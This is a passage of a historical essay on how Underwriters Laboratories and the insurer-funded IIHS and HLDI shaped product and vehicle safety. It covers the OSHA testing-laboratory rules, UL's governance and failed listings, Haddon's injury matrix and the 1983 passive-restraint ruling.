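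A 1922 auction in Brooklyn suggests how much dealers valued a UL listing. The auctioneer told a crowd of about fifty that a case of electrical receptacles was approved, and it sold for $10 a hundred. The buyer complained after finding that the receptacles were not on UL's list. When the auctioneer put the same case up again, the highest bid was $4. Some of the 60% drop may reflect distrust of the auctioneer after his false claim. Still, the dealers were bidding on the same goods, and Brearley says that most of the dealers were "the cheapest kind."

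Cities probably accepted the UL label more readily because public officials sat on UL's electrical council, so the label did not represent only the insurers' opinion. UL's authorized history cites the historian Scott Knowles (*The Disaster Experts*) among those who consider the councils significant in the history of American risk prevention.

The fire hose suit of 1911 had shown that as the mark became more valuable, it also became a legal risk for the insurers. Around the time the insurers stopped funding UL, C. F. Shallcross of the NBFU wrote to Merrill that the board needed to stay out of such disputes, and mentioned other disputes over wire and acetylene.

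### Two laboratories in the federal rules

Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. Soon afterward, OSHA issued a rule that accepted electrical equipment if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it. The rule gave two examples, UL and the Factory Mutual Research Corporation (the mill mutuals' testing organization). It did not define the phrase or specify how another laboratory could qualify.

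OSHA eventually found that 23 provisions of its workplace rules named UL, Factory Mutual or both. According to its notice in the Federal Register (1988), two provisions mentioned the laboratories as examples, eight used them to define "approved" equipment, and the other 13 called for one or both to test, list or approve particular products. OSHA changed these rules in 1988.

| Equipment | Rule before the change | Rule after the change |
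|---|---|---|
| Hoisting machines for certain scaffolds | must meet UL or Factory Mutual requirements | must meet the requirements of a nationally recognized testing laboratory |
| Fire extinguishers on vehicles carrying explosives | must have a UL or Factory Mutual listing or approval | must have a listing or approval from a nationally recognized testing laboratory |
| Small portable cans for refueling certain machines | must have UL or Factory Mutual approval, or be equivalent | must be "approved," which OSHA defines by reference to a nationally recognized testing laboratory |

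Before the change, a company that transported explosives had to use fire extinguishers approved by one of two private laboratories. If a third laboratory had tested the extinguishers by UL's own methods and obtained the same results, they would still have broken the rule. The company could not avoid the requirement by changing insurers or going without insurance.

### MET Laboratories goes to court

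Leonard Frier, a self-taught engineer, founded MET Laboratories in Baltimore in 1959 and decided in 1970 to compete with UL in certifying products. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) is a sympathetic account of his effort. In 1973 OSHA published a procedure for recognizing other laboratories but never put it into practice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA in 1976 and again in 1977, without result.

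MET sued in 1982. In a settlement the next year, OSHA agreed to work on removing the two names and creating a workable procedure for other laboratories. In a 1984 analysis, OSHA admitted that it had created "an OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly," and that this might really be a monopoly, because some of the equipment was tested by only one of the two laboratories.

OSHA then missed its own deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and a federal judge ordered the agency to finish the new rule within 120 days. (OSHA's *NRTL Program History and Background* puts a court order in 1983, but the 1988 rule describes that year's agreement as a settlement.)

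The rule, published in April 1988, created the program for Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories (NRTLs). An NRTL must be able to test the products it certifies. It must also inspect factories and check that manufacturers use its mark properly, as far as each product requires. It must be completely independent of the products' makers and sellers, and of the employers who have to use approved equipment. It also needs fair procedures for reporting its findings and handling complaints. A laboratory can apply for a single type of product, so a small specialist does not have to match UL's range.

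UL did not object to losing its special mention. At the hearing, its representative told OSHA, "Take it out." The only opposition OSHA recorded came from an association of contractors, which argued that the old system worked well and that the change could confuse people, who relied on labels from laboratories they knew.

According to OSHA (2002), MET received its recognition in May 1989. But OSHA had given UL and Factory Mutual temporary recognition for five years without making them meet the new requirements. Under this arrangement, according to Compliance Engineering, MET could use only a few dozen test standards, and only at its Baltimore site. It needed OSHA's approval to add a standard, which could take months or years, while UL could adopt a new standard immediately and open laboratories wherever it liked.

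Days before the five years ended in 1993, OSHA announced that it might extend the temporary recognition indefinitely. MET sued a third time. UL joined the case and argued that OSHA's job was workplace safety and that it had no authority to correct unfair competition. UL had readily accepted the removal of its name from the rules, but it defended the more valuable exemption.

In February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to complete its review of UL and Factory Mutual quickly. During the review, OSHA's lead auditor had already concluded that some UL programs, which let manufacturers do part of the testing, appeared to go beyond what the agency allowed. In March OSHA reinterpreted its rule to let a laboratory accept a manufacturer's test data if the laboratory kept the final decision. Manufacturers still could not certify their own products. UL won full recognition in June.

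According to Compliance Engineering, OSHA changed its reading of the rule because it could not realistically shut UL down. UL's programs affected billions of dollars of commerce, and nobody had shown that they endangered anyone. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that if one certifier becomes essential before a regulator looks closely at its methods, rejecting those methods may disrupt the whole market.

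### What competition did to UL

UL remained dominant for at least the first years of competition. By 1995 more than 10 laboratories had NRTL status, and MET's certification staff had grown from one person to 25 by 1992. Yet UL still had at least 80% of the market for listing electrical appliances and equipment, and well over 90% of the market for components. It benefited from its temporary exemption and from a century of familiarity among inspectors and buyers.

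Manufacturers gained more than the shares suggest, because they could now get quotes from several laboratories. Compliance Engineering reports that costs fell and waiting times improved dramatically, but it gives no figures. By the time the magazine *In Compliance* reprinted the article, more than 15 laboratories belonged to the program.

Federal rules still required independent approval of certain equipment after UL gained competitors, but the approval no longer had to come from UL. An employer could satisfy OSHA with MET's mark if OSHA had recognized MET for that product.

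### How much insurers did by themselves

Insurance rates could influence only people who bought insurance. By Baranoff's figures, insurers covered close to 60% of the property that burned in 1890, and more than 70% of property in the 1910s. A large minority of owners had no insurance, so they would have paid no surcharge for dangerous wiring. A city that adopted the Code could have its inspectors enforce it on those owners too.

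The later history also counts against the idea that insurers alone were enough. Rating bureaus lost their control over prices between the 1960s and the 1970s, which left insurers freer to ignore a common schedule. If that schedule had been the main reason to buy listed equipment, UL should have declined, but it was still dominant in 1995. This evidence is imperfect because OSHA's rules arrived just as the bureaus weakened and may have replaced some of the lost pressure.

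But the UL label spread about half a century before OSHA existed, so the agency was not the original source of its power. The most likely explanation for its early growth is that, as Brearley describes, contractors had to satisfy both a city inspector and an insurance inspector, who each looked for the label. The city inspector probably mattered more for ordinary buildings, since a small owner might accept a slightly higher premium but could not easily ignore a failed inspection. For factories and large stores, where a surcharge could run to hundreds of dollars a year, the insurer may have mattered just as much.

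Insurers were nonetheless hard to replace at the beginning, because they had helped pay for the Code and the laboratory. A city could adopt the Code and have its inspectors look for a label, so it didn't need to write a code or run a laboratory itself.

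## Who paid UL, who governed it, and which listed products failed

Fire insurers stopped paying for UL in 1917 but continued to govern it for about fifty years. Weil argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to underwriters whose own money was at stake. The claim about money fits the dates poorly, because UL relied on manufacturers' fees in the early 1920s, when its label was still spreading rapidly. An insurance executive still chaired UL's board at that time, so the claim that it answered to underwriters is better supported.

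| Period | Who paid | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 to 1916 | Insurers for buildings and equipment, manufacturers for tests | Insurers |
| 1917 to 1968 | Manufacturers | Mainly insurers |
| 1968 to 2011 | Manufacturers | A mixed board, with no interest holding more than a third of the seats |
| From the 2011 restructuring | Manufacturers, as customers of a for-profit company | The company's nonprofit parent |
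| Since the 2024 stock listing | The same customers | A nonprofit with about 95% of the votes |

### The split with the insurers

C. F. Shallcross of the NBFU wanted to keep the insurers out of lawsuits like the fire hose case. If the insurers no longer paid for the laboratory, manufacturers would presumably find it harder to accuse them of monopoly.

Merrill wanted more distance too, partly because of the NBFU's publicity. In a letter reprinted in UL's authorized history, he objected to press notices suggesting that the NBFU gave UL large sums every year, and warned that they "will not bear analysis" beside UL's published accounts. In the same letter, he credited the insurers with contributing a quarter of a million dollars and pointed out that the railroads had spent no such sum on laboratories to prevent accidents on their lines.

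The split had only a limited effect on UL's finances because manufacturers were already paying the operating costs of their tests. The board changed even less. A. G. Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, had been a director since 1909 and chaired the board from 1921 to 1938.

UL later argued that it owed no federal income tax because it was a nonprofit serving the public. The United States Board of Tax Appeals disagreed in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942). UL's charter barred dividends, and UL aimed to charge only what its services cost. But Arnold (1942), in the board's opinion, did not treat UL's nonprofit form as decisive, and the board found that part of UL's earnings had benefited private shareholders and individuals. Murdock (1942) dissented, stressing UL's "broad, general public service." The judges disagreed about whom UL served, but they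 did not rule on whether its tests were fair.

### Opening the board in 1968

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson called for a national commission on product safety, and UL faced the possibility that federal agencies would take over some of its work. At the 1968 annual meeting, UL's president, Baron Whitaker, announced that consumer representatives, government bodies, safety and standards experts, and public utilities could become members alongside insurers. No single interest could hold more than one-third of the seats on the board of trustees. The members who joined in 1969 included the director of the National Bureau of Standards, the commandant of the Coast Guard and a consumer columnist.

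The one-third rule prevented any one group from outvoting the rest, but UL still depended on manufacturers for income. The rule also ended control by the insurers, who paid fire claims but from then on neither funded UL nor had a majority on its board.

### A public company with a nonprofit owner

Manufacturers were paying UL about $700 million a year by 2006, according to the Picayune Item's *Safety testing company battling counterfeiters from abroad* (2006). UL was still a nonprofit and said it provided its services at cost.

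In 2011 UL's trustees approved a plan to move testing, inspection and certification into a for-profit company. The nonprofit parent kept research, education and standards writing. UL wanted access to capital and hoped to attract and keep staff more easily. Keith Williams, then UL's president, acknowledged that people naturally suspect executives of using such conversions to get rich. To address that suspicion, UL had the nonprofit own all the shares.

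That arrangement has since changed. The company, now called UL Solutions, listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, and its 2026 proxy statement calls 2025 its second year as a public company. UL Standards & Engagement, the nonprofit that writes UL's standards, is the controlling shareholder. A third body, UL Research Institutes, does safety research.

According to a filing by UL Solutions (2025), the company had 62.8 million Class A shares and 138.1 million Class B shares on October 24, 2025. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, so Class B made up 69% of the shares but 96% of the votes. A UL Solutions prospectus lists UL Standards & Engagement as the only holder of Class B shares, with 94.3% of the voting power after a further share sale.

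Outside investors therefore cannot take over the company or outvote the nonprofit. But UL now makes a profit, so it has lost an older protection. UL Solutions (2026) reported that it earned $71 million on revenue of $789 million in the fourth quarter of 2025. The nonprofit shares in those profits as the largest owner, so its control does not remove the financial interest in winning more business.

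### When the tested company pays

A manufacturer can pressure a laboratory by threatening to take its next product elsewhere. This threat was weak while UL had almost no competitors, but it became more serious after 1989, when OSHA began to recognize other laboratories. UL had no sales force until the late 1980s. Between 2001 and 2004 it added 400 customer-service agents, who largely separated its engineers from clients they had known for years. The authorized history treats this separation as a loss for customers, but it may have made UL more impartial, since engineers who rarely meet clients have less reason to please them.

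The company's size also offers some protection. UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts more than 80,000 customers, so few of them could do it much harm by leaving on their own. The company also has to protect the value of its mark, because few customers would want it if inspectors and shops stopped trusting it. This incentive works slowly, though, because a product may take years to fail.

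UL's early safeguards included councils of outsiders and fees that manufacturers owed whether or not their products passed, but UL could still hope for repeat business. UL also took pride in not acting as a consulting engineer for products that failed, which would have meant judging repairs it had sold to the manufacturer.

After a review in 1969, UL raised the number of follow-up inspections at factories from one a year to four. In 1977 it made about 254,000 factory visits, which it described as unannounced.

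UL lets some manufacturers carry out their own certification tests, under a program that covered 209 product types in 2004. *UL Self-Certification Program Raises Safety Questions*, by the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies, describes a lawsuit over an air conditioner made by LG, which belonged to the program. By the consultancy's account, LG never produced any such tests of the air conditioner. The plaintiffs said that some of the plastic parts burned too easily to meet UL's standard, and that UL had done no tests of its own to check. UL responded that it supervises the program and requires at least four on-site inspections a year. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit, but an inspector who reviews a company's test records does depend on the company to keep honest ones.

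UL can also withdraw its mark. The federal Lanham Act of 1946 protects certification marks from misuse if their owners control them strictly. In 1969 UL began to require manufacturers to reimburse it for losses from marking a product that did not meet its standards. This requirement gave manufacturers another reason to comply, but it also moved some of the cost of a bad listing away from UL, whereas a fire insurer that misjudges a product has to pay for the damage.

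Counterfeiters bypass all these checks. In 1997 US Customs seized more than two million products in a campaign against fake UL marks. About 14 billion genuine UL marks appeared on products that year.

### The sprinklers that did not open

The largest failure involved Omega fire sprinklers, which Central Sprinkler had sold since about 1982 for use in homes, schools, hospitals and nursing homes. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, explained how they worked in *Central Sprinkler Corporation and Central Sprinkler Co., Complaint* (1998). Heat should melt a small pellet and release a plunger, which frees several ball bearings. Two springs then help release the plunger's housing so that water can flow. A rubber O-ring seals the housing.

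In August 1997, UL tested Omega sprinklers made between 1983 and 1996, and 31% failed. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that their rubber rings could swell and keep water from leaving the nozzle. CPSC (1998) announced a recall of about 8.4 million Omegas the following year. It said 30% to 40% of the sprinklers removed from buildings for testing had failed. If that sample was typical, between 2.5 million and 3.4 million of the recalled sprinklers would not have worked in a fire. The agency had reports of 17 fires in which Omegas did not operate, with at least four people injured and more than $4.3 million in damage.

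The Los Angeles Times' *UL Drawing Fire on Product-Safety Tests* (1999) found that UL had not considered how key parts would react over time with chemicals common in sprinkler water, so a new Omega sprinkler could pass UL's test and then deteriorate. More factory visits would not have helped, because the inspectors also saw new sprinklers. Merrill said in 1914 that UL retested some products after long use, but by 1999 it rarely tested anything that had left the factory.

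The CPSC's complaint accused Central of selling a defective product, not of cheating on UL's tests. The slow response is harder to excuse. Central knew of a possible malfunction by mid-1996. UL blamed poor installation and unusual local water for more than two years, and stopped only after the CPSC accused it of misleading the public. In October 1998, fourteen months after UL's own tests, Central agreed in a settlement with the CPSC to ask UL to withdraw its listing of all Omegas. UL had tested older sprinklers, so it may have had more confidence in newer versions, but the settlement covered both.

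Insurers knew about the problem before most of the public did. Business Insurance's *Sprinkler heads under fire* (1997) reported that property insurers, fire officials and building engineers had known for some time about possible defects in Omega sprinklers made before June 1996. Even so, the sprinklers kept their listing until the federal lawsuit ended it.

Central's other sprinklers with rubber O-rings also had problems. Corrosion or contaminants in the water could disable them, and by 2003 Central had a program to replace 35 million, according to CPSC (2003). Star sprinklers, which another company recalled, did even worse. CPSC reported that 67% of those removed from buildings failed tests at laboratories such as UL and Factory Mutual.

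### Circuit breakers with dishonest labels

A circuit breaker cuts off the current in an overloaded circuit before the wires overheat. UL's calibration tests check that a breaker holds its rated current and trips within a set time when overloaded. In 1979 Reliance Electric bought Federal Pacific Electric, a large manufacturer of breakers. The next year Reliance told the Consumer Product Safety Commission that many Federal Pacific breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements.

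Reliance Electric (1980) announced that Federal Pacific had apparently used "improper practices" to obtain UL labels for most of its circuit breakers. A securities filing reproduced in InspectApedia's *FPE Fraud SEC Report* refers to "improper and deceptive practices" over many years. Reliance had reason to blame the previous management because it was in litigation over the matter. But a New Jersey court later ruled that Federal Pacific had broken the state's consumer fraud law by cheating in tests for UL approval, according to the American Society of Home Inspectors' *New Jersey finds Federal Pacific (FPE) Guilty of Consumer Fraud* (2005).

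UL's standard was strict enough to identify the faulty breakers, and CPSC tests confirmed that they failed some of the calibration requirements. The label was wrong because the tests behind it misrepresented what Federal Pacific was selling. UL's follow-up inspections were supposed to catch differences between the breakers tested and those sold, but it was the company's new owner that disclosed the problem.

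The danger posed by the breakers is less certain. Reliance argued that they would trip at most overload levels, and that the current at the remaining levels was too low to heat household wiring dangerously. In CPSC (1983), the agency said it could neither accept nor refute this. Gathering the necessary data would have cost several million dollars, and the agency's whole budget for the year was $34 million. It closed the investigation without deciding whether the breakers were safe. In a note added in 2011, it warned electricians and homeowners not to read the closure as a finding of safety.

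### Passing the wrong test

Halogen lamps, smoke detectors and toasters caused problems that did not involve fraud. After several halogen lamp fires, UL first told people to use 300-watt bulbs instead of 500-watt ones, and then had manufacturers add a "Hot Surface!" label. The CPSC found that 300-watt bulbs could also start fires, even though they had passed UL's fire test. UL took two more years to adopt a tougher test. UL's fire tests for pop-up toasters used no food, although reports of fires from stuck bagels and pastries were increasing.

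The Los Angeles Times also counted more than 350 smoke detectors that had not sounded in house fires. About one-third went back to the manufacturer for retesting and passed a UL smoke test, so repeating the test could not settle whether the detectors worked in real fires. In 2000, a television program made a different accusation, that alarms certified by UL's Canadian affiliate did not meet its standard. The affiliate ran 192 tests on 11 models in front of outside observers, and every model passed. This was a good answer to the program, but it did not show that the standard's tests reflected real fires.

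Asbestos is the extreme case, since it resisted fire, as UL's tests indicated, but killed people by damaging their lungs. By 1977, UL's ordinary listing covered "reasonably foreseeable hazards to life and property," while a separate mark, called classification, applied to products that UL had examined for particular dangers, such as shock and fire, but not for others, such as radiation. Classification made buyers less likely to mistake a fire test for a general promise of safety, but it could not help with a danger that nobody had foreseen.

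### Was UL too close to its clients?

In the 1970s, consumer advocates accused UL of being too close to industry. UL defended its methods before Congress and set up a consumer advisory council. The criticism returned in the 1990s, when outside experts and competitors also called UL too slow to investigate problems.

The Los Angeles Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 50 experts and officials and thousands of pages of court and CPSC documents. More than 90% of UL's revenue came from companies that paid for tests, and many fire-safety officials believed this made UL reluctant to set the strictest standards or follow up after a sale. UL usually made its decisions in private, and manufacturers had more opportunity to comment than the public. When outsiders asked for reasons, UL often cited client confidentiality.

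Debra Rade, UL's chief legal officer, replied that UL was "a completely independent organization." She said very few of the 17,000 kinds of product it tested posed a substantial hazard, and that its decisions took time because engineers paid close attention to detail. Patrick Coughlin, who ran a public interest group on fire protection, thought the critics were relying on anecdotes.

Rade and Coughlin were right that an investigation that looks for failures will find them, and that a few bad products among 17,000 kinds are weak evidence about the rest. But this does not explain why UL first blamed installers for the Omega's failures and first told lamp owners to change their bulbs. Both responses spared the manufacturer an expensive redesign, at least for a while. Dependence on fees could cause such delays, but so could ordinary caution. According to the authorized history, UL resolved these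 disputes "to the satisfaction of all involved," which is hard to reconcile with the CPSC's accusation that UL had misled the public.

In the 1970s the CPSC chose UL to draft a mandatory safety standard for televisions. UL's staff spent 7,000 engineering hours on the work and concluded that no mandatory standard was needed. The evidence may well have supported that conclusion, which also suited the television manufacturers that paid UL for tests.

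### Did UL prevent fires?

According to the authorized history, UL has prevented "untold thousands of injuries and deaths." This is plausible, but it is an assertion rather than an estimate. Even Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who challenged UL's standards for 20 years, said that a product with the UL mark was "probably safer than if UL were not around."

There is better evidence that UL's tests changed individual products. In the 1960s, a radio cracked open in an impact test and exposed a live part that a child could have touched. UL engineer John Drengenberg told the manufacturer, which reinforced the case, and months later he found the stronger version in a Sears store. This account is one employee's recollection.

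Such cases cannot show how many fires UL prevented nationally. Comparing labeled with unlabeled products would not show this either, because careful manufacturers may be more likely to apply for a label, and some of their products would have been safer anyway.

Long-term trends are also hard to interpret. In 1967 UL's chief engineer, E. N. Davis, told Congress that the country's fire problem was real but far smaller than in the era when whole districts burned. By then, cities had also adopted building codes, and builders had better materials and more sprinklers. These changes would have reduced fire losses even without UL's testing.

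UL also contributed to several of those improvements, so its effect can't easily be separated from theirs. It tested sprinklers, roofs and walls, and it worked with the Factory Mutuals, the National Bureau of Standards and another standards body to study how building columns behave in a fire. UL Research Institutes traces the Standard Time Temperature Curve to that study, published in 1919. The curve specifies how hot a test furnace must be at each moment, so that laboratories can rate a wall or column by how long it lasts. A building code can then require a column that lasts two hours. If the column holds during a fire, the code, the builder and the people who designed the test all deserve some credit.

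UL's tests could help only if someone used the results. In 1959 UL's new president, Merwin Brandon, traveled the country to ask city building inspectors whether they checked for UL-listed building materials. Surprisingly few had heard of the listings, and UL sent an engineer on a national tour to explain them. Electrical inspectors, by contrast, had relied on the UL label since at least the 1920s, so UL's influence probably varied widely by type of product.

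Measuring UL's effect properly would require records linking particular fires and injuries to particular products. Researchers could then compare similar cities that began to require listed equipment at different times. Whitaker complained in 1973 that such accident information was the "missing link" in product safety. He said manufacturers resisted stricter requirements unless someone could show that a product's design had contributed to accidents.

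## How auto insurers moved from driver campaigns to vehicle research, 1959 to 1983

Auto insurers had just begun to pool their accident records when UL's president complained in 1973 that product safety lacked such records. Every crash claim already linked a loss to a particular car, but the insurers had funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) for ten years before telling it to start collecting crash data.

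### Ten years of supporting other groups

Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, the associations represented more than 500 companies and 80% of the American auto insurance market, so only about a fifth of the market could benefit from IIHS's work without paying for it.

In its 50th-anniversary history, IIHS quotes the insurers' aim to "conduct, sponsor, and encourage programs" that would protect life and property on the roads. During its first decade, IIHS mostly supported other groups' work, passing the insurers' money to universities and other organizations that worked on highway safety.

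Most specialists at the time tried to prevent crashes, which they usually blamed on drivers. Since the 1940s, a few researchers had instead studied why some people survived them. Hugh De Haven, a pilot in the First World War, had survived a serious plane crash and wondered why other people died in milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had fallen as far as 150 feet and lived. He concluded that survival depended on what the person hit and how quickly the body stopped, as well as on speed.

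Researchers at Cornell, at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at an Air Force base in New Mexico extended this work to vehicles. They found that most people who died in car crashes could have survived if their cars had protected them better. In 1956, one insurer, Liberty Mutual, paid for a demonstration safety car based on the Cornell research. At least part of the industry therefore knew of the idea when IIHS opened, but the institute did not build its program around it until 1969.

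### Haddon's matrix

In 1969 William Haddon Jr., a public health physician, became president of IIHS. He had served as the first federal highway safety chief after Congress passed two road safety laws in 1966. The institute's board had voted to turn it into a research organization, and Thomas Morrill of State Farm, a large auto insurer, welcomed Haddon by praising the value of "unbiased scientific data."

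Haddon studied injuries the way other physicians studied epidemics. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), he explained that energy plays the part in an injury that a germ plays in an infection. A moving car carries energy, and the driver is hurt when the body absorbs too much of it too quickly. Anything that reduces or slows that transfer can prevent an injury, even if the crash still happens.

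He also distinguished active measures, which people must keep taking, from passive ones, which need no action from them. In his example, parents could protect children from polio by keeping them out of swimming pools every summer, but vaccination worked better because it did not depend on the children's behavior. In a car, an ordinary seat belt is active and a padded dashboard is passive.

Haddon's matrix sorts the causes of an injury by when they act and where they come from. In a hypothetical crash, a driver takes a bend too fast at night, leaves the road and hits a utility pole.

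| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | The driver has been drinking | The tires are worn | No sign warns of the bend |
| During the crash | The driver is not wearing a belt | The steering shaft moves toward the driver's chest, and the door flies open | The pole is close to the road and does not give way |
| After the crash | The driver has a condition that makes bleeding hard to stop | Fuel leaks from the tank | The ambulance crew has no first aid training |

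A campaign against drunk driving addresses only the first cell. If it works, it prevents the crash, but it has to persuade this driver again before every trip. A steering column that absorbs energy and a stronger door latch would leave the crash as likely as before, but they could save the driver's life. They would also help a sober driver who skidded on ice, and the carmaker has to install them only once.

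The vehicle cells were worth attention because crashes were common. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, an address from his time in government, Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would injure someone inside it before it was scrapped, although some people had argued that crashes were too rare for designers to plan for. He also cited preliminary research suggesting that energy-absorbing steering columns reduced drivers' injuries and deaths by 70% to 80%. That estimate was probably too high for crashes in general, since such a column does little for a driver whose car is hit from the side.

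Haddon described the matrix as an aid for finding options, with no formula for choosing among them. It does not show that money spent on cars saves more lives than money spent on drivers or roads. IIHS also continued to study drivers and roads. Its researchers examined the effects of lowering state drinking ages and documented the danger that right turns on red posed to pedestrians.

### Five miles an hour into a wall

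IIHS's first well-known vehicle tests assessed damage to cars and had little to do with saving lives. The institute began running cars into a flat barrier at 5 miles an hour in 1969, according to Automotive Fleet's *Insurance Institute Assesses Bumper Damage in Crash Tests*. Crashes at that speed rarely hurt people, but the repairs can be expensive.

Haddon showed films of the tests to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 1971. The New Zealand newspaper The Press reported the results in *'Built-in fragility' of cars* (1971).

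| Crash at 5 mph | Estimated repair cost, 1970 models | Estimated repair cost, 1971 models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front into barrier | $215.65 | $331.69 | 54% |
| Rear into barrier | $218.66 | $329.28 | 51% |

Haddon told the senators that none of these crashes should have caused any damage. He accused carmakers of ignoring better designs because they made more money from replacement parts.

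The next month the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, issued its first bumper standard. Starting with the 1973 model year, cars had to be able to hit a barrier at 5 miles an hour going forward and 2.5 in reverse without damage to their lights, fuel systems and certain other safety equipment.

IIHS says that its tests led to this standard. The tests began in 1969, so they could have influenced it, but the dates don't establish that they did. *Evaluation Methodology for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (Braun, Cronin and colleagues, 1977) traces the rule to a public meeting in April 1970 and a formal proposal that November, four months before Haddon testified. Its history of the rule does not mention IIHS.

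The connection to the law that followed is clearer. The senators who watched Haddon's films were considering a bill to let the government set standards for property damage as well as safety. Congress passed such a law in October 1972, and NHTSA used it to limit damage to the bodywork of cars, starting with the 1979 model year. In Reason's *Billion Dollar Bumpers* (1978), the consultant Jack Solomon, a hostile critic, blamed the "insurance lobby" for the whole federal effort.

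Solomon also disputed the evidence, citing a 1973 report in which a Society of Automotive Engineers team analyzed IIHS's data and found no consistent trend in repair costs. This is a fair objection to Haddon's suggestion that cars were getting more fragile, because two model years cannot establish a trend. But it does not apply to Haddon's other complaint, that a bump at jogging speed cost the owner more than $200 even in the better year.

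### Counting claims by model

In 1972 IIHS set up the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) to pool insurers' claims and compare losses by make and model. According to IIHS's *Membership*, insurers with about 85% of the US market for private auto liability insurance now send HLDI records of the cars they cover and the claims they pay. The records include the length of cover, the policy limit, the deductible, where the owner keeps the car, and information about the driver. They span six kinds of insurance, including collision damage, theft and injuries.

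HLDI's analysts use the vehicle identification number to find a car's exact model and year. They can then calculate three figures for each model:

- Claim frequency is the number of claims divided by the number of years of cover. If 1,000 cars each have a full year of insurance and their owners make 80 claims, the frequency is 8 per 100 insured years.
- Claim severity is the average payment per claim.
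- Overall loss is frequency multiplied by severity, or what the insurer pays per insured year.

The frequency and severity of claims can move in opposite directions, as they did after the bumper standard. In *Evaluation of the Bumper Standard*, LaHeist and Ichter (1981) studied 65,000 property damage claims from State Farm's files for NHTSA. Cars with the new front bumpers had about 30% fewer claims for front bumper damage than 1972 cars, but the average claim was 20% more expensive. The total cost per insured car fell by 15%.

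The new bumpers prevented damage in many minor crashes, so the remaining claims came from harder crashes and the average claim rose. Looking at that average alone would have made the bumpers seem harmful. A higher deductible can also raise the average claim without any change to the car, because owners pay for small repairs themselves. This is one reason HLDI needs to know the deductible for each policy. It also needs details about drivers, since a sports car may have more claims than a family sedan only because its owners drive faster.

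A laboratory can measure how a car holds up in a chosen crash, but not how often its owners will crash. One of HLDI's first findings, drawn from insurance claims, was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones. Many people had expected the opposite because they believed small cars were easier to maneuver and so avoided collisions.

Claims data also have limits. LaHeist and Ichter estimated from a national survey that 22% of cars were in a low-speed collision each year, and that the owners of 14% of cars reported the collision to neither the police nor an insurer. Nearly two-thirds of these collisions therefore produced no claim. A new model also has to be on the road for a while before it has enough claims to compare, whereas a laboratory can crash it as soon as it goes on sale. Claims data can be used to identify a model with high injury losses, but not to determine which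 part of the car is at fault.

The government had no data as good for comparing car models at the time. In the 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automobile Collision Data* reported to Congress that NHTSA had spent $15.8 million in three years on crash data that were still inadequate. Insurers already had to collect much of this information to run their business, so HLDI's main task was to get competitors to share it.

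### Insurers sue for a stricter rule

Airbags were the kind of passive measure Haddon favored, and IIHS ran crash tests to show that they worked. Highlights of the tests were presented to a congressional committee. But insurers had no practical way to get airbags into cars. An insurer that refused to cover cars without them would have lost nearly all its customers.

Insurance discounts were also too small to give buyers much reason to pay for safer cars. Solomon reported a calculation by the Auto Club of Southern California about the 1973 bumpers. A 10% discount on a typical $60 collision premium saved the owner $6 a year, which over ten years just exceeded the $50 the bumpers added to the price of the car. Solomon estimated that the added cost later rose to nearly $200, which would have taken 33 years to recover. He was arguing against the bumper standard, but the small savings also show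 why insurers who wanted safer cars turned to the government.

The government had already tried to make people use ordinary belts by requiring that many 1974 models not start until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated this, and Congress ended the requirement the same year. NHTSA later required passive restraints, either airbags or belts that closed around the passenger automatically.

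In 1981, under a new administration, NHTSA rescinded that requirement before it took effect. According to LSD.Law's summary of the agency's reasoning, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in 99% of cars, and people could easily detach these belts permanently. NHTSA said it could no longer predict that belt use would rise enough to justify a cost of about a billion dollars. State Farm and an association of independent insurers challenged the decision in court.

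On June 24, 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that NHTSA had been "arbitrary and capricious" in revoking the safety standard. The carmakers had argued that courts should treat the revocation like a refusal to issue a new rule, which judges rarely overturn. The Court held instead that an agency must justify revoking a safety standard as carefully as issuing one.

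All nine justices found that the agency had failed to consider an obvious alternative. If detachable belts were no use, it could have required airbags, which the rule already allowed. Five justices also thought the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, because people who sometimes buckled up might leave an automatic belt attached. The other four accepted the agency's reasoning about the belts.

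The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could keep the rule, change it or give better reasons for dropping it. In 1984 the government issued a new version of the rule, which the U.S. Department of Justice described as the product of nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation. Carmakers had to phase in passive restraints over four years, starting in September 1986.

The insurers in this case sued because the government had withdrawn regulation they wanted. Fire insurers had also relied on public authority when cities adopted the electrical code, but they had helped write that code and had paid for the laboratory behind it. The auto insurers needed a federal agency to both write and enforce the rule. The case is therefore weak evidence that an insurers' institute can replace a regulator.

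### Who pays for IIHS

IIHS's *Member groups* states that auto insurers and their associations "wholly" support both institutes. Each insurer pays a share of the annual budget equal to its share of the members' auto liability premiums, so existing members pay less when another insurer joins. New members pay 20% of their full share in the first year and reach 100% in the fifth.

More than 100 insurers now belong, and they write 94% of private auto liability premiums in the United States. An insurer that stays out to avoid the dues gives up access to the pooled claims data, which help members price policies.

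Carmakers do not fund IIHS's tests of their cars, including the crash ratings it has published since 1995, so unlike UL's clients they have no fees to withhold. The insurers that fund the tests also pay many of the claims when cars perform badly, which gives them a reason to want accurate results.

### Do repair bills set the agenda?

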